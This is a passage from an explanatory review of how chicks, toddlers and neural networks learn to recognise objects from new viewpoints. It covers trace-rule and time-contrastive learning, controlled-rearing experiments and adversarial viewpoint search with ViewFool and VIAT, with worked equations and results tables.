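where x is the code for the test picture, c is the average training code, and each σ sets how much one unit counts. In its simplest form, the model then chooses the right object with probability

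p = e^(−D₁) / (e^(−D₁) + e^(−D₂)),

where D₁ is the distance for the right object and D₂ is the distance for the lure.

In an invented code with two units, the first unit is 1 for the chick's own object and −1 for the lure. The second depends only on the angle, and is 0 at the training angle and 3 at some new angle. The average training code is (1, 0), the chick's own object at the new angle is (1, 3), and the lure at the training angle is (−1, 0). A linear read-out that uses only the first unit is right every time.

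If both units have equal weight, the distance is 9 for the right object and 4 for the lure, so the model chooses correctly less than 1% of the time. If the second unit has a weight of only 0.2, the distance for the right object falls to 1.8, and the model chooses correctly 90% of the time. The two cases use the same code and differ only in the weights used to turn it into a choice.

A chick could learn suitable weights from its first week. The angle changes constantly while the object stays the same, so a learner that gives less weight to whatever varies during training would give less weight to the second unit. Nobody has shown that chicks do this. Lee and colleagues fitted the weights to the chicks' own choices, which shows what weights could produce the behaviour but not how a chick would acquire them.

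Pak and colleagues doubted that the agents' visual layers caused the failure, because earlier networks had learned useful features in the same chambers. One study they cite, by Lee and colleagues, used networks with 18 layers trained on 240,000 pictures of both objects from all 12 ranges, whereas the agents had two convolutional layers and one object. Pandey and colleagues' later finding that a 4-layer network can learn the task is better support, although that network had a learning objective designed to produce useful features, and the agents' policy learned only from rewards. The agents may have lacked good features, good weights for choosing, or both.

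### Agents rewarded for approaching the object

A later experiment removed some of these doubts by giving agents a clearer incentive and better vision. In *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024) rewarded each agent at every step in proportion to how much of its field of view the object filled, so an agent received 0.25 when the object filled a quarter of its view. They then tested whether agents could recognise the object on a new background.

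The networks were compared with chicks that had spent five days with one object turning in front of one background picture. The chicks then chose between that object and a new one, on familiar and new backgrounds, with the viewing angle changed by 0, 30 or 60 degrees. They did well above chance on every kind of background and at every angle.

With the new reward, almost all the agents imprinted, unlike most of Pak and colleagues' agents. All 30 agents with a small encoder of three convolutional layers learned to approach the object, as did all 30 with a 10-layer encoder and 28 of 30 with an 18-layer encoder. But none solved the task. When the two objects appeared on different backgrounds, the background strongly influenced which one the agents approached. The small-encoder agents performed at chance whether both objects were on new backgrounds or both were on the familiar one.

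A change of background can't explain the agents' failure on the familiar background. In training, the object and its background always appeared together, so an agent could earn its reward by approaching the background, without telling one object from another. The chicks didn't need to tell objects apart either, but they still learned which object was theirs, so the difference here does seem to come from the learner.

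Garimella and colleagues tried several ways to stop their agents from depending on the background, but all the agents still depended on it. They gave some agents a simulated eye that responds to changes in brightness, because a moving object changes more than a still background. They gave others a memory for recent pictures, and trained a third group ten times as long. They also used encoders trained beforehand on simulated chick views, and large encoders trained on other images, including DINOv2 and Segment Anything, a network built to separate objects from their surroundings.

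The outputs of the large encoders showed that some parts of the networks separated the object correctly from the background. Garimella and colleagues suggest that the agents instead had difficulty discovering which features to use, which is the problem of choosing weights in the two-unit example.

This result does not directly apply to new viewpoints. The agents failed even when the background was familiar, so little can be learned from their scores about how much a change of angle would have lowered their performance. The study also used only five agents of each design in each of six rearing conditions, and all learned with the same reinforcement-learning method. The researchers list other limits, including the agents' simple bodies and single goal, whereas a real chick also has to find food, water and warmth.

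Together, the results from these agents and from Pandey and colleagues' networks show where the difficulty lies more precisely than the original argument did. Networks can extract features that distinguish the objects at new angles from the pictures available in a chick's chamber, but agents given good features did not learn to base their choices on them. For recognition, the remaining question is which training objectives produce such features. The time-based objective is a natural place to start, because a chick watching a rocking object sees one view immediately after another.

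## Learning from views that follow one another in time

Two images that reach a chick's eye a tenth of a second apart almost always show the same object from nearly the same angle, while images from different hours may show unrelated things. A learner that gives similar codes to images close together in time will therefore mostly group views of the same object, which is roughly what labels teach a network to do.

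If animals learn this way, swapping one object for another in the middle of a sequence should make them confuse the two, and they should learn very little from pictures shown in no sensible order.

### The trace rule

According to an old idea in neuroscience, Hebbian learning, the connection between two cells grows stronger when both are active together. Földiák (1991), in *Learning Invariance from Transformation Sequences*, proposed a version for pictures that arrive in sequence, in which the receiving cell's recent activity also counts. Rolls and Milward (2000), in *A Model of Invariant Object Recognition in the Visual System*, write an equivalent rule as

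Δw = α ȳ(t) x, where ȳ(t) = (1 − η) y(t) + η ȳ(t − 1).

Here x is the activity of one input, w is the weight of its connection and Δw is the change in that weight. The cell's output at time step t is y(t), and its trace ȳ(t) is a running average of that output in which older values count less. The learning rate α scales each change, and η, a number between 0 and 1, sets how long the trace lasts.

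An example is a cell with three inputs. The side view of a toy bus activates only the first, the three-quarter view only the second and the front view only the third. The cell's output is the weighted sum of its inputs. Its weights start at (1, 0, 0), so at first it responds only to the side view. The table shows how the weights change as the bus turns from side to front, with α = 1 and η = 0.5.

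| Frame | Output y | Trace ȳ | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | 1 | 0.5 | (1.5, 0, 0) |
| Three-quarter | 0 | 0.25 | (1.5, 0.25, 0) |
| Front | 0 | 0.125 | (1.5, 0.25, 0.125) |

After one turn, the cell responds a little to all three views. The plain Hebbian rule would have left the second and third weights at zero, because the cell's current output was zero when those views appeared.

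The trace rule needs other mechanisms to be useful. Rolls and Milward's four-layer network rescales each cell's weights to stop them growing without limit, and cells in the same layer compete, which lets different cells specialise in different objects. The network also worked better when the trace left out the cell's current output. Földiák's network learned to tolerate shifts in position, while an earlier version of Rolls and Milward's learned to tolerate changes of view, but with no more than seven stimuli.

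Slow feature analysis, which Laurenz Wiskott and Terrence Sejnowski published in 2002, searches for outputs that change as little as possible from one moment to the next. Each output must also vary by a fixed amount overall, so it cannot stay constant.

### Contrastive learning through time

Larger networks usually learn from timing through a contrastive loss, which rewards similar codes for neighbouring frames and different codes for frames far apart. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, used this version on simulated views from a chick's chamber:

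loss(t) = −ln { [e^(s₁/τ) + e^(s₂/τ)] / Σₖ e^(sₖ/τ) }.

Here, s₁ is the similarity between the codes for frames t and t + 1, and s₂ is the similarity between the codes for frames t and t + 2. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two codes, so it ranges from −1 to 1. The sum in the denominator covers all the other frames k in the batch, the group of frames processed together. The temperature τ, which was 0.5, sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity.

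Suppose three successive frames have the codes (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), and a frame from another moment has the code (0.6, −0.8). The first frame's similarities to the other three are 0.8, 0 and 0.6, so

loss = −ln [(4.95 + 1) / (4.95 + 1 + 3.32)] = 0.44.

Raising the similarity to the next frame by 0.01 would lower the loss by about 0.006. The same increase for the third frame would lower it by only 0.001, and reducing the similarity to the distant frame by 0.01 would lower it by 0.007. A training step that moved the similarities in these proportions, to 0.89, 0.02 and 0.49, would lower the loss to 0.32.

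The third frame barely matters because the loss adds the two neighbours' terms before taking the logarithm, so one close neighbour is nearly enough to make the loss small. The network has to connect distant views through a chain, in which each frame's code moves towards the next. The steps are also short, because the frames were a tenth of a second apart. An object that makes a full turn in 15 seconds turns less than 5 degrees between the first frame and the third.

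This loss does not define what an object is. In a chamber with only one object, a frame from another moment probably shows the same object, but training still pushes the two frames' codes apart. The network learns to encode whatever changes slowly, which could be the object's shape or the camera's position in the room.

Pandey, Wood and Wood's transformers nevertheless matched or outperformed the chicks when a read-out was trained on 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges, except for the smallest, single-layer model, whose performance dropped. Models of all sizes improved as the number of training images rose from 1,250 (about two minutes of simulated experience) to 80,000 (a little over two hours). The scores again depend on a read-out trained with labels, which the chicks did not have.

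### People who confused two faces

In 2001, Guy Wallis and Heinrich Bülthoff showed people sequences in which a head turned in depth while its face changed into somebody else's. Afterwards, people judged whether two pictures showed the same face. They were significantly worse at telling apart two faces that had appeared in the same sequence than two faces that had not. The trace rule predicts this result because it would link views of both faces in a sequence to the same cells.

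The order of the views seemed to matter as well. Wallis and Bülthoff's results suggested that seeing two faces close together in time merges them only if they also form a smooth movement. In a 2015 study of objects by Moqian Tian and Kalanit Grill-Spector, however, the advantage of smooth movement over mere closeness in time varied with the conditions.

Adults have already learned to recognise faces, so the experiment shows that timing can alter an existing skill. Only studies of newborn animals can settle whether timing produced the skill in the first place.

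### Monkeys that saw objects change during an eye movement

A related method uses saccades, the quick jumps that eyes make several times a second. *Temporal Contiguity Training Influences Behavioral and Neural Measures of Viewpoint Tolerance* describes one such experiment, in which people looked towards an object at one side of the screen. On half the trials, the object changed into a different one while their eyes were moving, without their knowledge. Isik, Leibo and Poggio (2011) report in *Learning and disrupting invariance in visual recognition* that after a few days, people mistook one object for the other at the altered position but could still tell them apart elsewhere.

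Li and DiCarlo (2008), in *Unsupervised Natural Experience Rapidly Alters Invariant Object Representation in Visual Cortex*, did the same to monkeys while recording from cells in the inferior temporal cortex. Each of these cells normally prefers the same object wherever it appears. When the objects were swapped at one position, the cells' preferences there began to change, in less than an hour according to Isik and colleagues. The monkeys were not instructed to link the two objects.

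The speed is puzzling because people took days to start confusing "greebles", invented objects that closely resemble one another, whereas the monkeys' objects were as easy to tell apart as a teacup and a sailboat. Nobody tested what the monkeys could still recognise. Isik and colleagues suggest that a large group of cells can distinguish objects even when individual cells have learned wrong links. In their simulations, wrong links reduced accuracy by about the same proportion on easy and hard tasks, but the loss was more noticeable on hard ones, where performance was already low.

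Li and DiCarlo's result concerns position, not viewpoint. Their later paper, *Unsupervised Natural Visual Experience Rapidly Reshapes Size-Invariant Object Representation* (2010), extended it to size. *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity* also concerns size. In that study, people saw two pictures in a row for a tenth of a second each, with an object about 2 degrees across in one and about 4 in the other. Pairs showing the same object should strengthen size tolerance, and pairs showing different objects should weaken it. These experiments support the learning mechanism but do not show that it produces viewpoint tolerance.

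### Chicks raised in slow and fast worlds

Controlled rearing lets researchers set the timing of everything an animal sees. In 2016 Justin Wood and Samantha Wood compared chicks raised with slowly and quickly turning objects. Chicks raised with slow objects recognised them from new angles, while those raised with fast objects became view-dependent. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* also reports that experience with slowly turning objects makes it possible to recognise objects at new speeds and against new backgrounds.

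One rearing experiment described there tested whether chicks recognise an object or only remember pictures of it. Ten of its chicks spent a week watching a solid-looking object make a full turn every 15 seconds. In some later trials, they chose between familiar views of their own object and views of it turning about a new axis. A chick that had only stored pictures should prefer the familiar views. In other trials, the chicks had to pick out their object despite a change of view, and they succeeded.

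The failure with fast objects is unexpected under the trace rule, which should produce more invariance when objects turn faster. If a trace lasts 300 milliseconds, an object turning at 24 degrees a second links views up to 7 degrees apart, and one turning ten times as fast links views up to 72 degrees apart. Perhaps successive views have to overlap, as they must in continuous transformation learning, a mechanism that Simon Stringer and colleagues described in 2006. A new view activates many of the same inputs as the last one, so the same cells respond and learn the few inputs that are new. The views need not be in order, but they must be close together, and an object that turns quickly on a screen jumps a long way between frames.

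Wood (2016), in *A smoothness constraint on the development of object recognition*, found that chicks developed object recognition in temporally smooth surroundings and that non-smooth surroundings impaired it. Many of the chicks that Wood and Wood raised with three abruptly changing pictures still recognised their object from new angles, so the impairment is not total. However, those pictures always showed the same object, so the chicks could still use its constancy from one second to the next.

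Another rearing experiment showed that the order of views matters. All the chicks saw the same pictures of real objects, but some saw them in natural sequences, in which successive pictures showed different sides of one object, while others saw sequences that mixed different objects. Chicks that saw the natural sequences learned to recognise the pictures. Most of those that saw the mixed sequences could not recognise even familiar pictures after more than 100 hours of seeing them.

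This is strong evidence that order matters, but the method allows another explanation. A chick's choices are informative only if it has become attached to what it sees, and the chicks may have become less attached to the mixed pictures. This is harder to check because an equipment fault left attachment data for only half the chicks.

Attraction to movement also complicates tests of recognition, because a chick's choice can reflect how an object moves as well as whether the chick recognises it. Such tests therefore need to match the speeds of the two objects. Earlier work had reported that chicks with equal experience of slow and fast objects preferred the slow ones. Lemaire (2020), in *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects*, repeated the test. Chicks had no significant preference between slow and fast versions of a blue cube, but strongly preferred the fast version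 of objects like those in the earlier study. At a lower frame rate, they preferred the fast cube as well. These results do not show that chicks learn well from fast objects.

Together, the experiments on speed, smoothness and order make it unlikely that chicks hatch with view-invariant recognition, though the mechanism that learns it may be inborn.

### Networks trained on toddlers at play

A toddler turning a toy over in its hands sees many views of one object in quick succession. Researchers first tried to exploit this with simulations. In *Embodied vision for learning object representations* (2022), a network used time-contrastive learning on what a simulated toddler saw while handling objects. Recognition improved greatly when the simulation combined several features of a toddler's vision, such as blur around the point of gaze.

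*Toddlers’ Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self‐Supervised Object Learning* (Yu, Aubret and colleagues, 2026) used real recordings from 38 toddler-caregiver pairs, who wore head cameras and eye trackers while they played with the same 24 toys for about 15 minutes. The toddlers were 18 months old on average. From each video frame, the researchers cut out a patch 14 degrees wide around the point where the person was looking. They trained an 18-layer convolutional network from scratch to give similar codes to patches close in time, then fitted a linear read-out on labelled patches and tested it on recordings from other pairs.

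For comparison, identical networks were trained on patches from the centre of the camera's view and from random points. The table shows how accurately the read-out named the toy; guessing would give about 4%.

| Where the simulated eye looked | Toddlers' video | Adults' video |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded gaze | 86.3% | 85.1% |
| Centre of the camera's view | 83.8% | 82.9% |
| Random points | 73.6% | 74.2% |

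Real gaze produced the best codes, but its advantage over the centre of the view was only 2 or 3 points. Wider patches lowered accuracy. With toddlers' gaze, accuracy was 80.5% for a patch nearly four times as wide, perhaps because it included more of the background.

These controls cannot isolate the effect of timing, because moving the simulated eye changes the pictures as well as their order. A better test would keep every frame and shuffle the order. Yu and colleagues did not do that, but they varied how far apart in time two patches could be and still count as neighbours, which changes only the pairing. For toddlers' gaze, accuracy peaked at 1.5 seconds, so linking views more than a moment apart helped. For adults' gaze, every increase above a thirtieth of a second made the codes worse.

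Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to adults looking away to another toy sooner. Across 28 toddlers and their caregivers, networks trained on one person's recording did better when that person looked at the same toy for longer without a break. Total time spent looking at toys mattered much less. Toddlers also looked at a toy in their hands for significantly longer than adults did.

The test did not hold back any viewpoints, however. The read-out had labels for all 24 toys, which other toddlers had turned freely in their hands, so it had probably seen every toy from many sides. A high score shows that the codes make the toys easy to separate over a wide range of views, but not how well the network would recognise a toy from a side it had never seen.

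### When a different object comes next

Views that are close together in time don't always show the same object, since people look from a cup to a spoon and a car drives out from behind a bus. In the toy bus example, if the third frame had shown a duck, the trace rule would have strengthened the cell's response to the duck by 0.125.

Some studies have avoided this problem by design. *Caregiver Talk Shapes Toddler Vision* (2023) pairs only pictures of the same object, and *A Computational Account Of Self-Supervised Visual Learning From Egocentric Object Play* (2023) also gives the learner views already grouped by object. Both show that linking views is useful, but the learner does not have to use timing to work out which views belong together.

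Isik and colleagues tested how much it hurts learning to link views of different objects by mistake. They trained a model of the visual cortex on faces and cars moving across the picture. The model linked the templates that were active during each 12-frame sequence, and it learned to tolerate shifts in position as well as a version with that tolerance built in did. They then swapped faces and cars at random during training. Swapping with a probability of 0.125 had a negligible effect, and 0.25 made no significant difference, especially when the model had many cells. Even at 0.5, a large population of cells classified the pictures reasonably well. Isik and colleagues think that redundant cells compensate for one another's errors. However, they trained and tested the model on the same altered sequences, and the changes in view were again shifts in position.

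Rolls and Milward found a similar result with moving stimuli. Their network performed well even when the trace from one object carried over to the next. At η = 0.5, the old trace halves with each frame and is below 1% of its starting size after seven frames, so long sequences produce far more links between views of the same object than between views of different objects.

Random errors also do little harm because they are spread across many objects. Suppose a toddler has 24 toys and half of all pairs of neighbouring frames show two different toys. If the other toy is equally likely to be any of the remaining 23, each toy has a link of strength 0.5 to its own other views and only 0.5/23, or about 0.02, to each of the other toys. But if the spoon always comes after the cup, all the cup's wrong links go to the spoon, and the cup becomes as strongly linked to the spoon as to its own other views.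 Wallis and Bülthoff paired particular faces in a sequence in this way, and people confused them.

Toddlers' play is irregular, but linking successive views of different toys still made learning from recordings of it worse. Yu and colleagues trained one network only on the periods when a person was looking at a toy, leaving out the transitions between toys. This network separated the toys more clearly than one trained on the whole recording of toddlers' gaze. A toddler could filter its experience this way only if it already knew where one object ends and the next begins.

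## Learning from a wider range of views

A learner can use timing to work out which views belong to the same object, but not to learn from views that never occur. Very large photograph collections contain rare views mostly by accident, so they are an inefficient source of such views. A smaller number of well-chosen views might work just as well. It is harder to establish whether a network that has learned from extra views of some objects does better with other objects that it has never seen from those angles.

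### Cars with missing angles

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, tested this with computer-generated street scenes. The scenes showed five car models at angles from front to side, divided into five 18-degree ranges. The researchers left five of the 25 combinations of model and range out of training, one for each model and each with a different range. A network might therefore have seen a Ford Thunderbird from the front and other cars from the side, but never a Thunderbird from the side. The networks had to name both the car model and the range of angles.

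Every training set had 3,400 images, but the number of combinations in it varied. With 10 combinations, each supplied 340 images, and with 20, each supplied 170. Any improvement therefore had to come from variety, not from more data. As the number of combinations grew, accuracy on the missing ones rose substantially. Accuracy on new images of the trained combinations fell a little, because each network had to learn more kinds of picture from the same number of examples. Photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable gave the same pattern.

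With more combinations, a network is also more likely to have seen a car from an angle close to the missing one. This could explain the improvement even if the network learned nothing about cars in general. The researchers checked this by starting with the combinations closest in angle to the missing ones and then adding more distant ones, and accuracy still rose.

The network had seen other cars from the angles missing for a given car. Cars also have similar three-dimensional shapes, a property that allowed transfer between objects in Leibo and colleagues' simulations. Madan and colleagues ran a harder test with views from side to back, angles from which the network had seen no car in training. More combinations in training helped on this test too, although some of those views still show much of a car's side.

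### Units that ignore the angle

The networks' two tasks conflict, because naming the car requires ignoring the angle and vice versa. Madan and colleagues compared a network whose convolutional layers served both tasks with a pair of networks that shared no layers. On trained combinations, the shared network did as well or slightly better. On missing combinations, the separate networks did much better in five network designs. Networks that shared only their early layers scored in between. A separate pair also beat a shared network with eight times as many units, so the number of units does not explain the difference.

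To find out why, the researchers measured each unit in the last convolutional layer. They averaged its activity for every combination of car and angle and rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1. If a unit responds most to one car, its selectivity and invariance are

S = (a − b) / (a + b), I = 1 − (highest − lowest).

Here a is the unit's average activity for its preferred car, and b is its average activity for the other cars. "Highest" and "lowest" refer to its activity for the preferred car across the five angles. The specialisation score is √(S × I).

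Suppose a unit's activity for the Thunderbird is 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 from front to side, and averages 0.1 for other cars. Then S is 0.8, I is 0.8 and the score is 0.8. Another unit has activities of 1.0, 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0 for the Thunderbird and also averages 0.1 for other cars. It still responds more to the Thunderbird than to other cars, so S is 0.6, but I is 0, so the score is 0. If the network saw the Thunderbird only from the front during training, the second unit would be enough to identify it from the front but useless from the side.

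Much like accuracy on the missing combinations, the typical score rose with the number of combinations and was higher in the separate networks. In the shared network, about half the units came to prefer a car and half an angle. This evidence is a correlation, so specialised units could be a by-product of whatever made the networks generalise better. Photographs rarely show each kind of object from a full range of angles, which may help explain the loss of invariance that Lindsey and Issa measured, although they used a different measure.

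### Views that come from moving

Madan and colleagues chose the viewing angles in advance, but an animal gets its views by walking and looking around. In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) studied what networks lose when an agent's movements are restricted. They trained vision transformers with a time-based loss on 80,000 images at a time.

The test used 16 objects, which combined four shapes with four colours. The shape score is the average similarity between the networks' codes for objects of the same shape, and the colour score is the same measure for objects of the same colour. Before training, the shape scores were about 0.07 and the colour scores about 0.90. After training on video from a head camera worn by an adult, networks with three, six or nine layers had shape scores of 0.63 to 0.71 and colour scores of 0.21 to 0.30. A single-layer network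 still grouped the objects by colour.

The researchers then used a virtual copy of a chick's chamber, where a screen showed one turning object with a different shape and colour on each of its two faces. Wood had found that chicks raised with such an object learned to recognise shapes. In the unrestricted condition, the simulated agent walked to random places while facing the object and moved its head in all directions at each one. Other conditions removed some of this movement but used the same number of images. The table gives the shape score followed by the colour score.

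| Condition | Transformer, 3 layers | Transformer, 6 layers | Transformer, 9 layers | Convolutional, 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free movement | 0.62, 0.12 | 0.84, 0.06 | 0.82, 0.03 | 0.97, 0.03 |
| Free movement, images shuffled | 0.18, 0.85 | 0.36, 0.48 | 0.21, 0.60 | 0.14, 0.84 |
| No head movements | 0.55, 0.18 | 0.27, 0.23 | 0.19, 0.21 | 0.96, 0.03 |
| Jumps from place to place | 0.44, 0.22 | 0.27, 0.23 | 0.18, 0.23 | 0.96, 0.02 |
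| Jumps nearer or further only | 0.46, 0.23 | 0.23, 0.19 | 0.20, 0.25 | 0.94, 0.03 |
| Jumps from side to side only | 0.86, 0.06 | 0.24, 0.23 | 0.20, 0.22 | 0.97, 0.03 |

Shuffling the views prevented both kinds of network from grouping by shape. The set of views was identical, so their timing mattered. Yu and colleagues' work on toddlers' video did not include this control.

The other restrictions affected only the transformers. With six or nine layers, their shape and colour scores both ended near 0.2, so they had stopped grouping objects by colour without starting to group them by shape. The three-layer results are erratic, and the network limited to side-to-side jumps beat the one with free movement. The researchers trained ten more three-layer networks in each of these two conditions. Nine of the ten with free movement learned to group by shape, compared with four of the ten limited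 to side-to-side jumps. That difference is only borderline significant, and most of the table's figures average only three training runs.

Convolutional networks grouped objects by shape under every restriction except shuffling. Head movements shift the object's position in the image, so part of what Pandey and colleagues call view diversity may teach tolerance to changes in position, which is built into convolutional networks.

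### Colour changes and shape grouping

Varied viewpoints were also not enough on their own. The networks in the table learned from copies of their images altered by random cropping, flipping, blurring, colour changes and conversion to grey. Pandey and colleagues removed these alterations and trained the transformers on the adult's video again. The six-layer network scored 0.05 for shape and 0.92 for colour, so it grouped objects by colour even after training on hours of video filmed while walking around.

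They then restored the alterations one at a time. Crops, flips and blurring made almost no difference. Changing the colours raised the shape score to 0.81, and turning some images grey raised it to 0.79. A network seems to start using shape when training makes colour unreliable, and seeing objects from many angles does not make it unreliable.

Animals do not receive recoloured copies of what they see, so the researchers looked for a natural equivalent in the eye, where most colour vision is near the centre of gaze. They kept colour only within a small circle and turned the rest of each image grey. In images 320 pixels wide, a circle with a radius of 7.5 pixels gave the six-layer network a shape score of 0.61 and a colour score of 0.35. With a radius of 30 pixels, the scores were 0.02 and 0.98. A more realistic simulated retina, tested with three-layer networks, worked well for lifelike objects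 (shape 0.60, colour 0.18), but for the original 16 objects both scores were 0.44.

Grouping by shape also differs from view-invariant recognition. The scores come from one picture of each object, so they do not measure whether a network recognises the object after it turns. A network that recorded only outlines would give a red and a blue triangle the same code and get a high shape score. It would fail to recognise the triangle when it turned and its outline narrowed. A network that recorded only colour would have a shape score near zero, yet it would recognise a red toy from every side if the lure were blue. The earlier chick-chamber networks are better evidence on viewpoint because they were tested on turned objects, though the tests used a labelled read-out.

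### Many views of a few things

Infants have to learn from only a few objects of each kind. Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025), in *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, analysed head-camera video from 14 infants aged 7 to 11 months, recorded at 87 mealtimes. They took one image from the video every five seconds and identified each individual bottle, bowl, cup, spoon, chair, table, door and window.

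On average, the most common object in a category accounted for 48% of an infant's sightings of that category, from 29% for chairs to 75% for tables. The three most common objects accounted for 78%. Pictures of the same cup were often nearly identical, but some differed more than pictures of two different cups, because the cup could be upside down, half hidden or on the floor. The pictures therefore formed clusters of similar pictures, with links between the clusters.

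To test whether this pattern helps, the researchers trained three small networks from scratch on six categories of 3D models, such as cars and chairs. The training images showed six objects from each category at random orientations. In one training set, each object supplied a sixth of its category's images. In the other, one object supplied 35%, about the same share as the most common objects had for the infant with the most data. The researchers then tested the networks on two new objects from each category. They ran a similar experiment with photographs of animals' faces.

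The uneven sets gave better results with every network and both kinds of picture, but the average gain was small, at 3.8 points. With 3D models and even sampling, one network scored 57%, where guessing would give 17%. The uneven animal set also included mirrored copies of some photographs, which may have helped for a different reason. The 62 training runs seem to have reused a few training sets, so they give little idea of how much the result depends on which object happened to dominate.

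Ramirez and colleagues suggest that learning how pictures of one cup can vary also teaches how pictures of another might vary. Their results are consistent with this idea but do not test it directly, because both training sets contained many orientations of every 3D model. The test included new objects but no viewing angles withheld from training. The infants did not take a recognition test.

### Searching for the angles that fool a classifier

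*ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) searches for views that make the network fail, whereas the studies above choose views without regard to where it fails. Abbas and Deny point out that adding rotated objects to a photograph collection is technically difficult on a large scale. *ViewFool* avoids this problem by first building a three-dimensional model of each object.

The model is a neural radiance field, a small network trained on about 100 pictures of one object taken from known camera positions. It gives a colour and a density for any point in space and any viewing direction. To produce a new picture, a program follows a line from the camera through each pixel and adds up the colours along it, with less weight for points behind dense ones.

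ViewFool then looks for camera positions from which an image classifier gets the object wrong. It describes a position with six numbers, three for rotation and three for shifts, and learns a bell-shaped distribution over them. The distribution should give a high average error and also stay wide:

average classification error + λ × spread.

Without the second term, the distribution would shrink to a single position. A wide distribution is more useful because nobody can place a real camera exactly, and because a mistake that occurs over a range of angles is less likely to come from a flaw in the 3D model.

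Calculating directly how the error changes with the camera position would take more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory for one picture of 400 by 400 pixels. ViewFool avoids this by trial and error. Suppose the distribution is centred on 30 degrees, and the program tries 20, 30 and 40 degrees and finds errors of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1. It multiplies each error by the distance from the centre and averages the results:

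(0.2 × −10 + 0.5 × 0 + 1.1 × 10) / 3 = 3.

The positive result moves the centre towards larger angles. ViewFool tries 50 positions at each of 100 steps, so it makes 5,000 pictures for each object.

Dong and colleagues tested it on 100 3D models. ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, correctly classified about 80% of ordinary pictures of these objects. Random camera positions within the search limits fooled ResNet-50 54% of the time and the vision transformer 48% of the time. Positions drawn from the learned distributions fooled them 89% and 82% of the time. Rotating the camera mattered much more than shifting it. When the researchers rendered the original 3D models, instead of the neural reconstructions, from the most effective position for each object, ResNet-50 was still wrong 91% of the time.

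### Training on the worst views

Those angles can serve as training data. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, built a method called VIAT that alternates between finding bad views and correcting the classifier. In symbols, it chooses the classifier's weights W to solve

minimise over W: the sum over objects of { maximum over p of [average error at views drawn from p + λ × spread of p] }.

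Ruan and colleagues find the inner maximum with ViewFool's search, but they replace its single bell curve with a combination of 15. An object can have several separate regions of bad angles, and a single bell curve finds only one, so the combination lets training cover more of them.

The experiment used 1,000 3D models from 100 categories, with nine objects per category for training and one for testing. The program searches once for bad views of every training object. It then trains the classifier for 60 passes on a mix of one picture from those views to every 32 ordinary photographs. On each later pass, it updates the search for only one object per category. The bad views of one sofa were much like those of another, so half the time the program uses the views found for a different object in the same category. Sharing views also helps because those found for any one object become less varied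 late in training.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for ordinary photographs and for the worst views of the 100 test objects.

| Training | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, worst views | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, worst views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 85.6 | 9.0 | 92.9 | 29.1 |
| With usual views of 3D models | 85.8 | 19.3 | 92.8 | 46.5 |
| With random views | 85.8 | 33.5 | 92.8 | 67.3 |
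| With worst views, one bell curve | 85.7 | 58.8 | 92.7 | 82.0 |
| With worst views, 15 bell curves | 85.7 | 59.6 | 92.6 | 83.1 |

The classifier also improved on objects it had not trained on. Alcorn and colleagues had found little improvement on new objects, probably because they used only 30 objects, although the two experiments also used different networks and ranges of pose.

Random views, which need no search, accounted for 38 of the 54 points the vision transformer gained and about half of ResNet-50's gain. Searching for the worst views accounted for the rest. Using 15 bell curves instead of one added only about a point here, and 3 to 5 points on views that the original ViewFool search had found. Accuracy on ordinary photographs barely changed.

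ResNet-50 still did 26 points worse on the worst views than on photographs, and the vision transformer did 9 points worse. Ruan and colleagues made a public test set of 100,000 pictures, on which their vision transformer scored 75.5%, compared with 29.4% for the best of 40 conventionally trained classifiers. That comparison probably overstates their method's advantage, because the test set's 1,000 objects appear to be the same ones they used for training and testing.

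### Other pictures and other angles

On pictures from other sources, the gains were much smaller. The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy on five sets of pictures.

| Test pictures | Photographs only | With random views | With worst views |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V, fooling views found by ViewFool | 28.2 | 32.8 | 39.0 |
| MIRO, objects seen from all round | 57.4 | 58.8 | 65.9 |
| CO3D, videos of people walking round objects | 64.7 | 64.9 | 66.0 |
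| OOWL, objects from several angles | 51.4 | 51.2 | 52.1 |
| ObjectNet, household objects at random rotations | 35.9 | 36.0 | 37.4 |

Small gains on CO3D are unsurprising, since its videos mostly show objects upright. The small gain on ObjectNet is more worrying, because its objects are randomly rotated. Much of ObjectNet's difficulty may come from something other than viewpoint, such as cluttered rooms, or the classifier may have learned to handle rotated objects mainly when they look computer-generated. These scores cannot distinguish between the two explanations. On videos of real objects from another collection, the gain was 5.5 points for cameras but less than one point for chairs and shoes.

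The search covers only some of the possible views. The camera can circle an object completely, but its range is limited to 60 degrees about a second axis and 140 about a third so that people can still recognise the objects. The pictures used to build the three-dimensional models also come from the upper half of the sphere around each object, so its underside is largely missing. The training therefore does not directly prepare a classifier to recognise a truck from below, and the worst-view scores do not measure how well it would do so.

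Wider searches would take more computation. With 100 trial pictures at each of 50 steps, the first search over 900 objects requires rendering 4.5 million pictures. Each later pass requires about 100,000, because it updates only 100 objects, with 10 steps each. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) report in an extended version, *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, that their search is 160 times as fast as ViewFool. Much of the speed comes from a quicker kind of radiance field. Every training object still needs its own set of pictures from many known positions, which ordinary photograph collections do not provide.

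The extended version also tests models that learn from pictures and captions, including CLIP and BLIP. In 2023 these models still did poorly at the worst views, though they did well on some other unfamiliar kinds of picture. The extended version also adds a method for guaranteeing that a classifier's answer won't change within a certain distance of a given viewpoint, based on how the classifier responds to many small random changes of camera position.

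In all of this work, the classifier learns only from two-dimensional images and their labels. The radiance field that produced the images contains the object's three-dimensional shape, but the classifier never receives that shape.

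## Learning three-dimensional geometry from several views at once

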